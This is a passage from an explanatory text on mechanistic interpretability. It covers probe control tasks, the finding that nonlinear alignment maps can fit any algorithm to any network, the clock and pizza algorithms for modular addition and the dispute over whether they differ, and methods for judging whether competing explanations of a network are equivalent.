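Research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. Suppose a probe learns to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's activity. For the control task, the researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to recover these labels. The language model cannot have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

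If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, the 97% would be poor evidence that the model encodes parts of speech. It would be much better evidence if the probe scored only 60% on the random labels.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, list this among several proposals for balancing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and say that researchers never settled how to strike that balance. They show that the same problem arises with interchange interventions.

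### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the small XOR network, each variable of the algorithm had its own neuron. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map. The map converts a layer's activity into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. Researchers swap those numbers between two runs, then reverse the map to get ordinary activity back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which mix the neurons' activity in fixed proportions, but the definition of a causal match does not require the map to be linear.

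Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some pattern of activity in that layer leads to that answer.
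- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce every output in practice.

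A map can create a match. Suppose, for example, that a network has memorised XOR. Its one hidden neuron has an activity of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively, and the output is true if the activity is between 1.5 and 3.5. Nothing in the network computes OR, but a map can convert the activity into the OR of the inputs and a label for the input.

When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), swapping the OR gives the combination "OR is true, input is (0, 0)". No input produces this combination, so the map can convert it into any unused activity, such as 2.1. The output is then true, as the algorithm requires. Doing this for every such combination gives 100% accuracy, but only because the map already contains the right answers.

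The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm chooses a name by working out the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to language models with up to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, the match was 100% even for models with random, untrained weights.

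The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex enough map matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's ability did. This makes the linear result more informative, although linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

The flexible maps failed when the researchers tested them on names absent from their training data. Tests on new sentences had not revealed the problem because those sentences used familiar names. A researcher who wants to know whether a map captures something in the network should therefore test it on examples that differ in kind from its training examples.

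Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, because networks seem to encode some information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. That choice depends on an assumption about how the network stores information, and high accuracy under the chosen map does not by itself confirm the assumption.

### The clock and the pizza

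In one well-known case, inspection did find a difference between networks that gave the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.

Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. There are two ways to add them:

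- The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.
- The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees.

The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which an attention layer can do. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute.

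The two algorithms also differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. With a single circle, and with w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, their scores for a possible answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
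| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed so that it added its inputs. Both learned the task perfectly. In the fixed-attention transformer, the scores depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers then removed all but one circle from this network's representation of the numbers. For each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With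 only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain distances.

As the researchers increased how much of the standard attention the networks kept, the networks changed fairly sharply from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern.

Two details limit what this case shows. The networks gave the same answers but different scores, so someone could have detected part of the difference from the scores alone. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left a detailed analysis of the others for later work.

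### One algorithm or two

Later studies have questioned whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a more general method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it must be 10.

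In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, and several circles together identify the right number. The groups are approximate because a prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues still accept that the clock and the pizza are different ways to carry out this method, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

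Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that networks of both types implement the same algorithm. They studied hundreds of trained networks, examining all the neurons associated with a given circle together. If the attention layer had added the angles, the inputs to the next layer's neurons should have formed a circle. But they formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock.

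This is good evidence that the standard transformer does not follow the clock algorithm exactly, but it is weaker evidence that the two types work in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also applied the two measures from the 2023 study. They conclude that the two types are very close under every measure, yet in their table they call the difference on one measure "very strong". The results for the two types overlap, so the measures cannot classify every network correctly, but typical networks of each type still differ. They also found that a few neurons in the standard transformers combine the inputs in a more complex way, which they attribute to attention.

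The disagreement has continued. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, mentions the unified account but still cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that several algorithms can solve the same task. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard network as using the clock algorithm.

The dispute is partly about how much detail the definition of an algorithm should include. The networks share an algorithm if it is defined as "use several circles to narrow down the answer", but they may not if the definition also specifies how each circle combines the two numbers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without one, two groups can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two networks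 use the same mechanism.

### Whether explanations have to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network has several valid explanations. One view is that an explanation only has to be useful, for example by helping people predict or control the network. They cite a dispute over a method that searches for alignments automatically. Critics objected that its interventions could activate pathways the network does not normally use. Its defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model.

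This pragmatic view is reasonable when the competing explanations lead to the same predictions about everything someone plans to do with the network. An engineer who wants the small XOR network to behave like an OR gate only has to set h₂ to zero, whether h₂ is best described as AND or as NAND with its values reversed.

A good-enough explanation is less satisfactory when people want to predict what a system will do in untested situations, where different explanations may lead to different predictions. It is also hard to judge whether an explanation is good enough when nobody knows the right answer, as someone does in the audit of a model with a planted objective.

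Barez and colleagues distinguish this pragmatic approach from an ambitious one that aims to understand the network completely. The number of valid explanations is a greater problem for the ambitious approach, though some of them may be the same explanation in different words. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

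Stricter causal criteria could eliminate some explanations. The full theory of causal abstraction, which interchange interventions only partly implement, requires an explanation to account for all the network's activity and justify leaving anything out. This should help rule out circuits that work in isolation but omit neurons that matter in the full network. It would not solve the problem of flexible maps, which can pass any number of interchange tests.

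In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an explanation without stating what it is, so they don't need to choose one. They create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the internal activity of one network's variants is closer to that of their own original than to that of the other network. If it is equally close to both, the networks probably work in the same way.

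They tested this on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the underlying programs sorted the list and two counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program. The method also separated two families of language models that earlier studies had found to use different circuits for completing sentences with the right name. The average similarity was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

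However, the method requires knowing which parts of a network belong to the circuit, so the result could depend on which of several valid circuits the researcher chooses. It also measures similarity with linear transformations, so it relies on an assumption like the one Sutter and colleagues examined.

Another response is to combine several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework borrowed from cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation must satisfy many criteria. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also draw on neuroscience and propose a repeated procedure for turning separate findings into cumulative knowledge. Combining methods helps most when they would fail for different reasons. The evidence for the pizza algorithm, for example, came from the scores, from their sensitivity to each input and from removing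 circles.

Researchers can also report what all the valid explanations share, much as Ramesh and colleagues proposed for families of plasticity rules. In the XOR network from the appendix, all 12 perfect alignments treat the same first-layer neuron as AND or its negation and the other two neurons in that layer as OR or its negation, so this conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between the alignments.

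The neuron roles that the perfect alignments share may also rule out some of the circuit interpretations. If the appendix numbers the neurons the same way throughout, half of the 24 interpretations reverse the roles of two of these neurons. The alignments are evidence against that half, although the researchers interpreted the circuit separately from the rest of the network. The shared roles also depend on which explanations the researchers considered. They searched 56 formulas built from AND, OR and NOT, and a wider search might find a perfect alignment that gives these neurons other roles.
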